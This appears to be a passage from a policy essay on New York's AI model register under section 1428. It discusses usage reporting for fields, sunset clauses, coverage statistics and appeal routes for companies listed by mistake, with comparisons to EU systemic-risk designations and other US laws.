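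Reviews of a law tend to add requirements. In September, Hochul said that New York could look into requiring an AI "kill switch". According to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, a successor bill would introduce independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power that companies use. These ideas may have merit, but an office that proposes changes to its own law has little reason to suggest a shorter form. The law should therefore require DIGIT to report which fields its staff used and for what decisions. A field that nobody had used in two years would then be removed unless DIGIT gave a reason to keep it.

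An expiry clause, or sunset clause, goes further by ending a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. New York uses them often. The same New York State Senate budget report describes a new programme that fits speed restrictors to repeat speeders' cars and ends after five years. Section 1428 has no expiry date.

Legislators can get into the habit of extending temporary laws. New York's budget also extended a trial of self-driving cars for another two years, and in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act that had been due to expire. Temporary laws can also lapse by default. Until July 2023, the United States required chemical plants to report their stocks of substances that terrorists could use. Few legislators had argued for abolishing the programme, but Congress failed to renew it in time, and officials lost the power to demand those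 reports or inspect the plants.

An AI register could avoid both problems by making some parts permanent and others temporary. The contact list could be permanent because it costs little and would be badly needed in an emergency. Fields about models, and any duty on customers, could expire after three years unless the legislature voted to keep them. By then, legislators would have figures on how the register had worked.

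### Measures of coverage

Those figures should include the estimated number of models missing from the register, broken down by the reason for their absence. Without them, a legislature can't judge whether the scheme is suitable for its aim. The registrar could also publish:

- the share of entries that developers had confirmed in the past six months;
- the share of sampled entries that turned out to be wrong;
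- how often officials consulted the files;
- the cost of the scheme per registrant.

A directory of emergency contacts is especially easy to test. Once a year, DIGIT could call each company's first contact at two in the morning and record how long it took to reach someone who could answer a question about a model. New York's register would be serving its purpose if six of eight companies responded within an hour, but not if only two did.

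### Appeals against a wrongful listing

Companies can end up on a register by mistake. A developer might file out of caution and then find that its model used less compute than it thought. The European Commission might designate a model as a systemic risk because of a benchmark score that later proves unreliable. The company could then face extra duties, higher fees or suspicion from its customers.

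In the EU, a developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but no sooner than six months after the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. This stops companies from repeatedly filing the same request, but six months is a long time for a small team whose model has already fallen behind newer ones.

New York's section 1428 provides for a hearing before a penalty but has no procedure for leaving the list. A company can usually challenge a state agency's final decision in court within four months, but suing to correct a compute figure is expensive. DIGIT could offer a simpler route by answering removal requests within 30 days and refunding the fee if the company had never met the tests. It could mark the entry as disputed until it decided.

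Appeals have to be faster when a mistake in the registry would do a firm more harm. A firm that New York lists by mistake loses some money and staff time. If the law banned unregistered models, a firm that the registrar wrongly left off would lose its customers the same day, so the law would have to let it keep selling until a judge or an independent official heard its case.
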